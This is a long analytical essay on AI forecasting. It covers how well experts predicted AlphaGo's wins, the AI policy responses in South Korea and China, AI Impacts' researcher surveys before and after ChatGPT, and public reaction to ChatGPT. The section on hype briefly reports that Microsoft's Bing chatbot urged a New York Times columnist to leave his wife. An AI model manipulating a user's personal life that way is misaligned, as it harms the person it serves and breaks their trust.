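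Brundage reported these conversations after he knew about the win over Fan Hui, and people remember good forecasts better than bad ones. Some written forecasts don't have this weakness. Bob Hearn of Dartmouth College made a rough calculation in *How long until a computer beats a pro*, on a mailing list for Go programmers. In *Provocative Question* (Althofer), a discussion on a Go players' forum, one participant guessed about five years "at least". Brundage reports that Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in programs' strength.

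| Year made | Forecaster | Basis | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Hearn | faster computers alone | about 2040 |
| 2008 | Hearn | intuition | about 2018 |
| 2011 | Yamashita | trend in programs' strength | 2015 |
| about 2012 | forum participant | guess | 2017 or later |
| 2014 | Coulom | judgement | about 2024 |
| 2015 | Bowling | judgement | 2020 at the latest |

Most of the forecasters were predicting play at the level of top professionals, though they did not all mean exactly the same event. Three of the six dates are within about two years of the Lee Sedol match, and Bowling's limit also held. This collection of surviving forecasts is too small and haphazard to show what the typical expert believed, but it does show that an informed person could have expected the result by 2020. A large survey of AI researchers later in 2016 came too late to record what they had expected of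 Go before the match.

Hearn's longer forecast failed because he underestimated how much the programs themselves would improve. Programmers had told him that doubling a program's computing power gave it an advantage worth about half a stone, so a full stone took four times the power, or about four years of hardware progress. The program was eight stones behind a professional, which made 32 years. He knew that this calculation left out better methods, but thought they might shorten the wait by only about a decade. Yamashita's trend line included both hardware and software progress, and its date was only a year or two early.

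Still, many people were surprised. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, said that researchers "did not expect this to happen so soon" (Conn, 2016, *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*). The president of the British Go Association said machines were five to ten years ahead of where he had expected them to be (Kling, *Update on Computers Playing Go*).

### How far AlphaGo was ahead of the trend

According to *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, the program Zen rose from 1-dan on the KGS server in 2009 to 5-dan in 2012. It was ranked 6-dan when DeepMind tested it against AlphaGo in 2015, so it had gained four ranks in three years and then only one in the next three.

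Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between those two rates. DeepMind measured playing strength in Elo points and equated about 230 points with one amateur rank. Fan Hui was 979 points, or a little over four ranks, above Crazy Stone, the best of the older programs. Programs would have closed that gap by about 2019 at the earlier rate and by about 2028 at the later one. For Lee Sedol, whose strength Brundage put at around 3,500 points, the dates are about 2021 and 2036. These dates are approximate because ranks and ratings match only roughly, but Coulom's guess falls comfortably between them. His forecast seems reasonable given the trend at the time, which was about to change.

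The trend had begun to change before DeepMind announced AlphaGo. In December 2014 two researchers described a neural network that, without searching, beat an older search program in 86 percent of games. A magazine headline from that month, listed on the Chess Programming Wiki, said neural networks looked "set to thrash the best human Go players". A Facebook program built by one or two people then gained two or three ranks within months. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen, reportedly using neural networks, briefly reached 7-dan.

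Brundage's main argument was about hardware. DeepMind's own tests give these ratings, with about five seconds of thinking time per move for the programs:

| Player | Processors (CPUs) | Graphics processors (GPUs) | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, many machines | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| Fan Hui | – | – | 2,908 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1,929 |
| Zen | 8 | 0 | 1,888 |
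| Pachi | 16 | 0 | 1,298 |

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui 5–0 ran on many machines. The single-machine version was about as strong as he was and might have lost some games. With one graphics processor, AlphaGo's rating fell to about 2,200, which Brundage considered only slightly better than the older programs Crazy Stone and Zen. He concluded that AlphaGo was probably better than they were on equal hardware, but by much less than the headline result suggested.

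That argument goes a little too far. In this test, DeepMind gave the smaller versions of AlphaGo two seconds per move but gave Crazy Stone and Zen about five, which favored the older programs. Design also made a large difference on identical hardware. When DeepMind removed only the quick simulated games from the single-machine version, its rating dropped from 2,890 to 2,177. Crazy Stone could not have used eight graphics processors, so AlphaGo's ability to turn extra hardware into strength was itself an advance.

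Brundage also adjusted for effort. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, including experts in computer Go, while rival teams were tiny. A large group of excellent researchers should make faster progress, so their success is weaker evidence that the problem was easy or the method general. This is a good reason to be less impressed by the algorithm, but it doesn't make the date much less surprising, because someone forecasting the date in 2014 also had to foresee that a company would spend so much on a board game. Google had just bought DeepMind, though, which was a strong hint that a company might.

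Brundage thought AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the reported trend, and possibly not ahead at all if the trend is adjusted for hardware, data and staff. Rival programs improved rapidly, so "a few years" is a better estimate than "a decade".

The match against Lee should have surprised AI researchers much less. Before it began, Brundage extrapolated from DeepMind's figures on hardware to five minutes of computation per move and got a rating close to Lee's, without assuming any improvement in the program. He gave AlphaGo "a very good chance" of winning. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had told Conn in January that he could not confidently predict that human supremacy would last much longer.

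Go professionals drew a different conclusion from the same news because they judged AlphaGo by its past games, while Brundage judged it by how quickly it could improve. They had studied the October games, in which AlphaGo played below Lee's level, and the leading players expected an overwhelming human victory, according to a university memo that Lynn wrote when AlphaGo was 2–0 ahead. Lee himself was confident of winning "at least this time", a remark quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Man vs machine* (2016), though even he seems to have expected machines to win eventually.

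### South Korea's trillion won

The match was a national event in South Korea. The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* quotes a Korean Go correspondent who described a gloomy night when many people drank. On March 17, two days after the last game, President Park Geun-hye announced that the government would spend 1 trillion won (about $860 million) on AI by 2020. Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* quotes her calling the country "ironically lucky" that the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it the importance of AI before it was too late.

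Part of the money was for a new research centre. Samsung, LG Electronics, Hyundai Motor and three other companies agreed to join and planned to invest about 3 billion won each, according to Futurism's *Boosting AI in South Korea*. That comes to about 18 billion won, less than 2 percent of what the government promised.

Two days is too little time to design a five-year programme and recruit six large companies, so officials had probably been working on parts of it already. They were certainly paying attention to AlphaGo before the match. In February, Kim, Ahn and Choo (2016) explained its methods in *AlphaGo의 인공지능*, a report paid for from a science ministry fund, and warned that human superiority at Go might end sooner than expected. The match almost certainly determined when Park made the announcement and how she justified it, but we don't know how much of the trillion won she would have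 promised without it.

At a strategy meeting on August 10, 2016, the government chose AI as one of five areas for growth and approved an AI project worth 768 billion won, which may overlap with the sum announced in March. Lee Dong-wook, a researcher at the state's science-planning institute, said that applicants competed fiercely for the money and that some presented existing projects as AI. Sociologists of expectations would predict this relabeling, and it means that official spending figures overstate how much new research the match produced. On December 27 the government published a long-term plan for an "intelligent information society". Sung and Hwang (2017), in *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies*, credit the match with making such terms familiar to the general public.

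### China's plan of July 2017

China's State Council issued its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* on July 8, 2017, and published it on July 20. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that pushed the United States to greatly expand its science spending. At first glance, the timing seems to support the comparison, since China's national AI plan appeared less than two months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Go also has a special place in Chinese culture. Private groups had reacted much earlier. By the end of March 2016, a Chinese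 team was preparing to challenge AlphaGo, according to Fortune's *This Chinese AI Team Is Taking on Google’s AlphaGo* (2016).

But the government's interest in AI came before either match. In July 2015, three months before Fan Hui played AlphaGo in London, the State Council named AI as one of eleven priorities in its "Internet Plus" policy for spreading digital technology through the economy. In May 2016 the National Development and Reform Commission and other agencies issued a three-year AI plan under the same policy. SPRi, a South Korean software policy institute, includes it in a dated list of national AI plans. The premier mentioned AI in his annual report to the legislature in March 2017, two months before Ke Jie's match in Wuzhen. That match can't have started the 2030 plan, because a plan that sets targets for many ministries takes longer than six weeks to write.

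The Lee Sedol match is a more plausible influence, since it came 16 months before the plan. Its effect is hard to isolate because other governments were also planning for AI. Japan set up an AI strategy council in April 2016, and the United States published a national AI research plan that October. No American champion had lost to AlphaGo, so a government could plan for AI without such a defeat. Rapid progress in deep learning and corporate spending on it could have prompted all of these plans.

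The match may still have helped officials in Beijing win support for a more ambitious plan or publish it sooner. Drafts or minutes from before and after March 2016 could help test this. People who compare the match to Sputnik make a stronger claim, that a single shock changed China's direction, but the policy of 2015 contradicts it. South Korea fits the comparison better, because its president announced the money within days of the match and named it as a reason.

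### How people describe the match ten years later

DeepMind's account of AlphaGo has changed. In January 2016, Silver and Hassabis hoped that people could "one day" extend their methods to problems such as climate modelling and disease analysis. When the match ended later that year, Google wrote on its blog that it was "still a long way" from a machine that could flexibly learn the full range of human intellectual tasks, which it called the hallmark of true artificial general intelligence.

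On the tenth anniversary, March 10, 2026, *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) described the match as the beginning of the modern era of AI. Hassabis wrote that he knew at the moment of victory that the technology was ready for science. The 2016 posts had also mentioned science, but as a hope. He traced a path from Move 37 to general intelligence, which the 2016 posts had described as a long way off, and wrote that DeepMind's "ultimate goal is on the horizon". Brown and Michael noted the same kind of revision in other fields.

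Hassabis was more cautious in an interview that spring, Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI* (2026). He said that "maybe, looking back on it now", the match was where the modern era began. He also said that Move 37 was not creativity of the highest kind, which would require a system to invent a game as deep and beautiful as Go, and that today's systems were "nowhere near" doing so.

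Whether AlphaGo was a step towards general AI depends partly on which later systems built on it. Hassabis connects it to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won him a share of a Nobel Prize, to the mathematics program AlphaProof, to the algorithm-finding agent AlphaEvolve, and to Google's general model, Gemini. Dean agrees about AlphaProof but argues that AlphaFold and AlphaEvolve do not seem to use AlphaGo's ideas, despite their names. When DeepMind applied AlphaGo's successors to practical problems, she reports, the gains were useful but modest, such as about 4 percent in video compression at YouTube. A different Google team introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in 2017. Gemini also uses some of AlphaGo's techniques, according to Hassabis, so AlphaGo belongs in the history of general AI as one of several sources.

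Lee Sedol's recent remarks also vary with the setting. In a comment on Hassabis's anniversary page, he called AlphaGo a "definitive preview of the AI era". At a lecture that July, reported in Seoul Shinmun's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌* (2026), he said that AI was overwhelmingly capable within limited areas and that direction and philosophy were up to people. He also said AI had widened the gap between the top Go players and the rest, because the best players make better use of it.

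In 2016 Brundage wrote that DeepMind had shown "general approaches for building narrow systems", and that such progress did not imply much progress towards a single system that could do many things. That distinction is still useful. Less than seven years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he also asked whether anyone should be surprised if Google soon announced a personal assistant that was highly competent with language, and found the question difficult to answer.

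## What AI researchers forecast before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that converses and writes text on request, on November 30, 2022. A few months earlier, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, had asked hundreds of AI researchers to forecast AI progress, and in October 2023 it put nearly the same questions to a larger group. Researchers in the first survey gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, while those in the second gave the same chance by 2047. Few landmark AI demonstrations have large expert surveys from both before and after them. But AI Impacts did not design these surveys to measure a reaction to ChatGPT, and some of the answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that it changed every researcher's mind.

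### Surveys from 2009 to 2016

Michie polled computer scientists about human-level machines in 1972. Seth Baum and colleagues surveyed attendees of an AGI conference on the same topic in 2009. In Armstrong's figures, AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, so the attendees' forecasts are a poor guide to the views of the whole field.

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom reported a broader poll, from 2012 and 2013, on when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave such machines a 50% chance of existing by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

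AI Impacts ran its first survey in 2016, after AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, yet researchers gave later dates than in earlier surveys. On the question most like the earlier ones, the median date for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI was 2057. The earlier surveys listed in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) had medians between 2035 and 2050.

The most likely reason is that AI Impacts had made the milestone harder. It asked about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It changed the definition partly because it feared that earlier respondents were imagining a fairly low level of ability. The apparent rise in experts' pessimism between the 2012 and 2016 polls was therefore probably due mainly to the changed question rather than to AlphaGo.

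The 2016 survey can't show how researchers reacted to AlphaGo either, because AI Impacts has no answers from before the match.

### How the answers become one date

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences to take its survey. It repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) compares the results. The survey covers both HLMI and *full automation of labor* (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions concern what is feasible, not what companies have put into use.

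| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors invited | two conferences | random half of two conferences | five conferences and a journal |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 50% date for HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% date for FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

No respondent named any of these dates as the group's forecast. AI Impacts calculated them in several steps.

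Half of the respondents get the *fixed-probabilities* version, in which they say how many years it will be until the milestone has a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of having happened. The other half get the *fixed-years* version, in which they give the probability that the milestone will happen within 10, 20 and 50 years (40 instead of 50 for HLMI, because of an old typing error that AI Impacts kept for consistency). The analysts fit a smooth curve called a gamma distribution to each person's three answers, which gives that person's probability that the milestone will have happened by each future year. They then average these probabilities for each year and find the year in which the average reaches 50 percent.

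Suppose three researchers' curves put the chance of HLMI existing by 2047 at 95, 40 and 15 percent. The average is 50 percent, so the group's date is 2047, even though two of the three researchers think HLMI probably won't exist by then.

Averaging the years instead would not work, because some people answer "never", which the analysts enter as 100 million years. Adamczewski (2024) reports in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that in the 2023 data, among people who gave a number of years until an even chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20 years and the mean was 1,310.

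Adamczewski also criticises the gamma curve, which has only two adjustable numbers and so cannot always pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. But when he replaced the gamma with curves that match every answer exactly, the group's forecast hardly changed.

### From 2061 to 2060 to 2047

In the six years after AlphaGo's match, the forecast date for HLMI moved by one year, which is too small a change to be meaningful. AI Impacts first reported 2059 for the 2022 survey, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in a preprint of the same study that small changes to the computer code and data cleaning moved it to 2060. Those six years included the invention of the transformer and the release of GPT-3, a language model that could already write plausible articles.

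To keep forecasting the same date, a person has to shorten their expected wait by a year each year, because answering "45 years" in every survey pushes the date back. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) notes that the expected wait had shrunk from 45 years in 2016 to 37, slightly faster than time was passing. By October 2023 it had fallen another 13 years, to 24, in little more than a year.

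The uncombined answers also became more optimistic between 2016 and 2023. These medians involve no fitted curves:

| Median answer | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI | 15, 40, 100 | 5, 20, 50 |
| Chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years | 1%, 10%, 30% | 10%, 30%, 50% |
| Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of FAOL | 50, 90, 200 | 40, 70, 100 |
| Chance of FAOL within 10, 20 and 50 years | 0%, 0.01%, 3% | 0%, 2%, 10% |

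*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the 2016 median for a 50 percent chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) as 100 years instead of 90, which would make the later change slightly larger. The medians show that researchers' forecast dates moved earlier over the seven years, but they can't show how much of the change happened after ChatGPT.

Grace and colleagues statistically tested the change between 2022 and 2023 among people who received the fixed-probabilities version. If there had been no real change, differences as large as those they found would be very unlikely (p = 0.0001 for HLMI and 0.0052 for FAOL).

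The FAOL date moved 48 years, much further than the HLMI date, but it is also less stable. Between 2016 and 2022 it had moved 28 years in the opposite direction, with no obvious cause, while the HLMI date stood still. Far fewer people answer the FAOL question, and when a date is more than a century away, a small change in probabilities can shift it by decades.

The two changes are nearly the same as a share of the remaining wait. The wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and the wait for FAOL from 142 years to 93, about 35 percent in each case. The date by which researchers gave HLMI a 10 percent chance moved only from 2029 to 2027, but this cut the wait from seven years to four, or by 43 percent. Describing the HLMI revision as "thirteen years" makes it sound more specific than it was, because researchers answered roughly as if everything would take a third less time than they had thought.

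### The dates for particular tasks

The survey also asks when several dozen narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a hit song, will be feasible for AI. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year. Each respondent answers for four tasks chosen at random.

For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50 percent date moved only 1.0 year earlier on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 moving later. This seems to cast serious doubt on the headline 13-year shift, since one might expect people who forecast an earlier date for all tasks together to forecast earlier dates for individual tasks too.

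Much of the difference arises because researchers expected most of the tasks soon. In 2023, they expected all but six of the survey's 39 tasks within ten years, and a task expected in five years can't move 13 years earlier. If the wait for such a task shrank by 35 percent between the surveys, its expected date would move about nine months earlier, from 2027 to early 2026. A task expected in ten years would move two and a half years earlier. The average change of one year is therefore on the low side, but it doesn't contradict the HLMI result.

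Grace and colleagues rank tasks by how much their forecasts changed. Writing a novel or story for The New York Times bestseller list comes first, followed by translating a newly discovered language with the help of one bilingual document. A hard university mathematics contest, simple Python programs and open-ended factual questions also rank high, while StarCraft, LEGO and laundry rank near the bottom. If researchers had become more optimistic about AI in general, or if more optimists had joined the sample, one would expect a more even change across tasks. Instead, the biggest changes were mostly for work with words and symbols, at which language models had visibly improved. The exact order is partly due to chance, because each task received only about 250 estimates in 2023 and fewer the year before.

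Researchers gave later dates than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare. (According to their preprint, all 32 tasks had appeared in 2016 with minor edits, so the comparison may leave out some of them.) The dates for automating the work of surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople also moved later, and only the date for AI researchers' work moved earlier. In 2016, the median respondent had expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers within ten years and AI researchers within fifty.

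So by 2023 researchers expected machines to do everything sooner than they had previously forecast, but to do most of the individual tasks on the list later. Some of the delay may reflect real disappointment, for example with driverless trucks. But the wording of the question also pushes dates back, because AI Impacts asked how many years remain and nobody can answer with a date in the past. If respondents in 2016 expected a task to be done by 2022, a respondent in 2023 who doesn't know that a laboratory has already done it must name a later year. AI Impacts kept every old task on the list, even if its own staff thought a machine had already done it, and a specialist in one area may not know what has happened in another.

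### What the wording does

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) should not come before full automation of labor (FAOL), because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation that way. Yet researchers forecast FAOL 69 years after HLMI in the 2023 survey, and more than 60 years after it in every survey. In the 2016 survey, their median estimate of the chance within 20 years was 10 percent for HLMI and 0.01 percent for FAOL.

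AI Impacts put the two questions to different random groups, so most respondents had no chance to notice the conflict. Nobody knows what causes it. The questions differ in more than their definitions:

- Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without a major disruption.
- Before the FAOL question, people estimate dates for four particular occupations, and then name an occupation that they expect to be among the last to go.
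- Some people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- Others may answer FAOL as if it meant that employers had actually replaced everyone, although the wording rules this out.

Thinking about a surgeon or a salesperson probably brings to mind obstacles that thinking about "every task" does not, so the FAOL answers could be the more careful ones. Mowshowitz disagrees in *AI Impacts Survey*, arguing that the two dates make no sense together, that researchers were thinking more clearly about HLMI, and that the FAOL date is useful only for comparison with other answers to the same question.

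Adamczewski prefers to combine them. He gives both questions equal weight and takes the median probability for each year instead of the mean. His recalculation of the FAOL forecast also differs slightly from the published one:

| 2023 forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

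The choice of method can therefore move the headline date by 26 years, twice the change from before to after ChatGPT. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. His stronger point is that people who have two dates available choose the one they like. Of seven academic works he found that cited either date from the 2023 survey, six gave only the date for HLMI.

Forecasts also depend on whether the survey asks about fixed years or fixed probabilities. In 2023, the fixed-probabilities group put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the fixed-years group put it 34 years away. The raw answers differ in the same way. The median answer for when the chance would reach 50 percent was 20 years, but the median answer for the chance within 20 years was 30 percent. AI Impacts had seen the same difference among researchers in 2016 and among online workers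 in earlier tests. It doesn't know which version is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight.

Both effects are good reasons to distrust any single date, but much weaker reasons to distrust the change between surveys. AI Impacts used the same versions each time, and a bias that makes every answer ten years too late doesn't change the difference between two answers. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

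Researchers' forecasts also differ from each other far more than the average forecast changed. In the fixed-probabilities group, the middle 70 percent of answers for when there would be an even chance of HLMI ranged from seven to fifty years away. On whether FAOL will arrive by the later decades of this century, answers cluster near "almost impossible" and "almost certain". Many researchers seem unaware of this disagreement, since 44 percent said "not much" when asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about HLMI.

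### Was it ChatGPT?

The 2023 survey added researchers from four venues to the two covered in 2022. If the added researchers expected HLMI sooner, the forecast date would have moved without anyone changing their mind. Grace and colleagues therefore looked separately at respondents who had published at the two original conferences, 58 percent of the total, and found their opinions very similar to those of the full sample. For FAOL, the dates from the old and new groups differed by about six years, while the date shifted by 48 years between the surveys.

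Participation bias is harder to dismiss, because about 85 percent of those invited did not take part. In a discussion of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one commenter argued that researchers who don't worry about AI's risks may have ignored the invitation and would have answered differently. AI Impacts had tried to prevent this by describing the topic vaguely and paying $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. It also compared public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61 percent as common among the respondents, and women 66 percent as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply.

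Most of these traits had little connection with the dates people gave, but respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. This difference could not produce the shift by itself, because even going from a sample with no such respondents to one made up entirely of them would move the date by only about 11 years. The survey also did not mainly attract enthusiasts, since just 7.6 percent said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive.

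These checks concern who replied in 2023. Bias in who replied could explain a change since 2022 only if the bias itself had changed, for instance because ChatGPT made excited researchers more willing to open the email, which nobody can rule out. The share of participants who quit before the end did change, falling from 27 percent in 2022 to 5 percent in 2023. AI Impacts also draws a new sample for each survey, so it can't compare the same researchers' answers over time.

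Many respondents could also have known the earlier result. The invitation linked to past surveys, and the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed academic paper of 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. People who remembered that their colleagues had said "about 2060" would probably have stayed closer to that date, which would make the measured shift too small.

The change in opinion was probably real, but ChatGPT was only one of its possible causes. Between the surveys, OpenAI also released GPT-4, Google released Bard, Microsoft built a chatbot into Bing, and Anthropic released the first two versions of Claude. Thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development, and well-known researchers signed a statement comparing the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Governments began to discuss regulation. Additional surveys in January and April 2023 might have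 separated the effect of ChatGPT from that of GPT-4.

ChatGPT should have surprised these researchers less than it surprised the public, because it was a refined version of language models that OpenAI had already offered to programmers. GPT-4 gave specialists more new evidence than ChatGPT did about what language models could do. But many respondents worked in areas far from language, and the free chatbot may have been their first chance to try such a model at length.

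Answers to another survey question suggest that researchers did not see a sudden acceleration in their own areas. AI Impacts asks people whether progress in their area was faster in the first or the second half of their time in it. The share choosing the second half was 67 percent in 2016, 56 percent in 2022 and 60 percent in 2023. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for five years, so the second half included everything since ChatGPT. Perhaps progress was concentrated in language, and people in other areas changed their forecasts because of what they saw there.

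Researchers did not become more worried about AI when they began to expect it sooner. The average probability they gave to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023, and the share who put it at 10 percent or more fell from 48 to 38 percent. The median stayed at 5 percent, as in 2016. Support for giving AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49 to 68 percent between 2016 and 2022, when the forecast date for HLMI barely changed, but only to 70 percent in 2023, when that date moved much closer.

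### Metaculus and the survey of 2024

Metaculus forecasts could in principle show how expectations changed between the surveys. Grace and colleagues report that the median forecast for the first public announcement of a general AI system was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. They took the 2039 figure from a literature review that the research group Epoch AI published on January 17, 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT's release and two months before GPT-4's. They looked up the 2031 figure in January 2025.

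The eight-year fall therefore happened mostly or entirely after ChatGPT's release. That period included the release of GPT-4 and nearly two years of other models, so the fall does not measure the reaction to any one of them. The 2039 figure may already include any immediate response to ChatGPT. Isolating that response would require the medians from late November and mid-December 2022, and outdated forecasts would make even that comparison imprecise.

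The forecast dates are easier to interpret than the changes in them. Before GPT-4 existed, Metaculus forecasters already expected general AI eight years earlier than the date AI researchers gave in October 2023 for HLMI. Part of that gap comes from the difference in milestones, since a general system need not be cheaper than every human worker. But others who followed AI closely also gave early dates. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, put its median at 2043 in January 2023, and Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, had put hers at 2040 in August 2022, before ChatGPT. For such people, ChatGPT mostly confirmed a trend they had already seen.

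In 2024, AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers for the fourth time and received 1,580 responses. It titled its summary *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The title suggests that researchers' forecasts had moved earlier again, in a year without a release as famous as ChatGPT. That would fit a response to steady improvement better than a response to a single shock, but the title doesn't give the size of the shift. The summary also calls the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, but AI Impacts' own 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

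The survey results took a long time to appear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026) still cited 2047 as the median forecast from the most recent large survey, whose answers were by then two and a half years old. The same review put the central estimates of prediction markets and of models based on computing power in the 2030s.

Respondents to the 2023 survey gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050. BNN Bloomberg reported Claude's proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, about 24 years earlier. Alpöge's part in the proof may mean that the milestone has not strictly been met, because the survey required a machine to work "without more input from humans".

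## What the public came to expect after ChatGPT

Most people could only watch Deep Blue and AlphaGo play, and they relied on experts and journalists to explain the moves. ChatGPT was a free website where anyone could type a question and judge the answer. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) reports that it had 100 million users by February 2023, little more than two months after its release. Americans became much more worried about AI over the following months. It is harder to tell whether they also came to expect powerful AI sooner, because pollsters seldom asked them when they expected it.

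### A demonstration that anyone can try

ChatGPT's users chose their own questions, whereas a match tests one skill at a task the company has chosen. OpenAI could not have prepared the program for the exact requests of millions of strangers, so ChatGPT avoided the main weakness of the Georgetown translations of 1954. A lawyer who gave it twenty problems from the previous week's work learned something about its value to lawyers that she could not have learned from a game of Go.

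But trying a program can also mislead people. A fluent answer sounds right even when it is wrong, and often only someone who already knows the subject will notice the error. Bareis points out that people who chat with a program are tempted to imagine a person behind the replies, which psychologists call the ELIZA effect. OpenAI's welcome page invited users to "Ask me anything", although the first version could not look anything up. It produced likely sequences of words, based on text from the internet up to 2021, and sometimes invented facts. People who had not tried it mainly saw the answers that others shared, which tended to be the most impressive or ridiculous.

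OpenAI had already let the public try DALL·E, which makes pictures from descriptions, but people discussed it far less than ChatGPT. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) suggests three reasons. Far more jobs involve writing than drawing, machine-written text is harder to recognize than machine-made pictures, and Microsoft's backing made ChatGPT look important. The last reason can't explain the first wave of interest, because the news about Microsoft's investment came mostly in January.

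### Who spoke first, and how favorably

Rauchfleisch and colleagues collected about 3.8 million tweets that mentioned ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users in 117 countries between its release on November 30, 2022 and February 1, 2023. They used GPT-4o mini, a later OpenAI model, to label each tweet as positive, neutral or negative towards ChatGPT. In a manual check, 87 percent of the labels were correct.

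The same model guessed the occupations of about 494,000 users from their descriptions of themselves. The researchers then used O*NET, a database of jobs, to look up how much writing, programming and mathematics each occupation requires.

About 51 percent of the tweets were neutral, 31 percent positive and 18 percent negative. Statisticians, information security analysts and programmers were among the first to join the discussion, while writers and editors joined later. People in mathematical jobs were more favorable than average, and people in writing jobs were less favorable. On December 10, a user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools. Writers, editors and art directors responded with many hostile tweets.

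These differences are small. Each additional point of mathematical skill raised the odds of a positive rather than a neutral tweet by about 9 percent, and each additional point of writing skill lowered them by about 10 percent. With so many tweets, even slight differences are statistically significant.

The discussion became more critical over the two months. Rauchfleisch and colleagues conclude that this happened because the people who joined later were more sceptical, not because early enthusiasts changed their minds. Later users were less positive on average, but the calculation uses one average per user, so it can't detect whether anyone changed their mind. The results by country also fit the explanation poorly. Users in individualistic countries joined earlier than others but were more negative, which should have made the first weeks more critical.

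A tweet's sentiment also doesn't show how much progress its author expects from AI. A novelist might have attacked ChatGPT because she thought it was useless, or because she expected it to replace her within five years. Both tweets would get a negative label, although the second reflects much higher expectations of AI.

### Did promotion create the excitement?

Bareis argues that a few powerful people and an excited press "hyped" chatbots into importance. He read the websites of six companies, public statements by 17 well-known technology figures and 86 New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024, looking for recurring metaphors and stories. He finds a narrative with four parts:

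- Companies presented language models as sources of knowledge, although the models were built to produce likely text.
- Journalists dwelt on uncanny behavior. A New York Times columnist, for example, published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged him to leave his wife.
- Newspapers described competition between companies as a battle. Google's chief executive told the paper that the word "race" sometimes concerned him.
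- Prominent people spoke of salvation or extinction, as in the two open letters of 2023.

Bareis chose the articles by hand from several hundred search results, so his method can show what the story was but not how common it was. He also defines hype as exaggerated and implausible, so his conclusion depends on his own judgement of what was plausible. One of his examples is Bill Gates's claim that AI was as revolutionary as mobile phones and the internet. YouGov (2026) found that 63 percent of Americans had used AI by February 2026, which makes Gates's comparison look less exaggerated than it did in 2023.

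Bareis's own account contains evidence that promotion alone did not create the excitement about ChatGPT. In August 2022 Meta, a far larger company than OpenAI, released a chatbot called BlenderBot, which gave wrong answers and flopped. He writes that ChatGPT had the same faults, yet it became popular immediately. If famous backers and a receptive press were enough to create such excitement, BlenderBot should have created it first.

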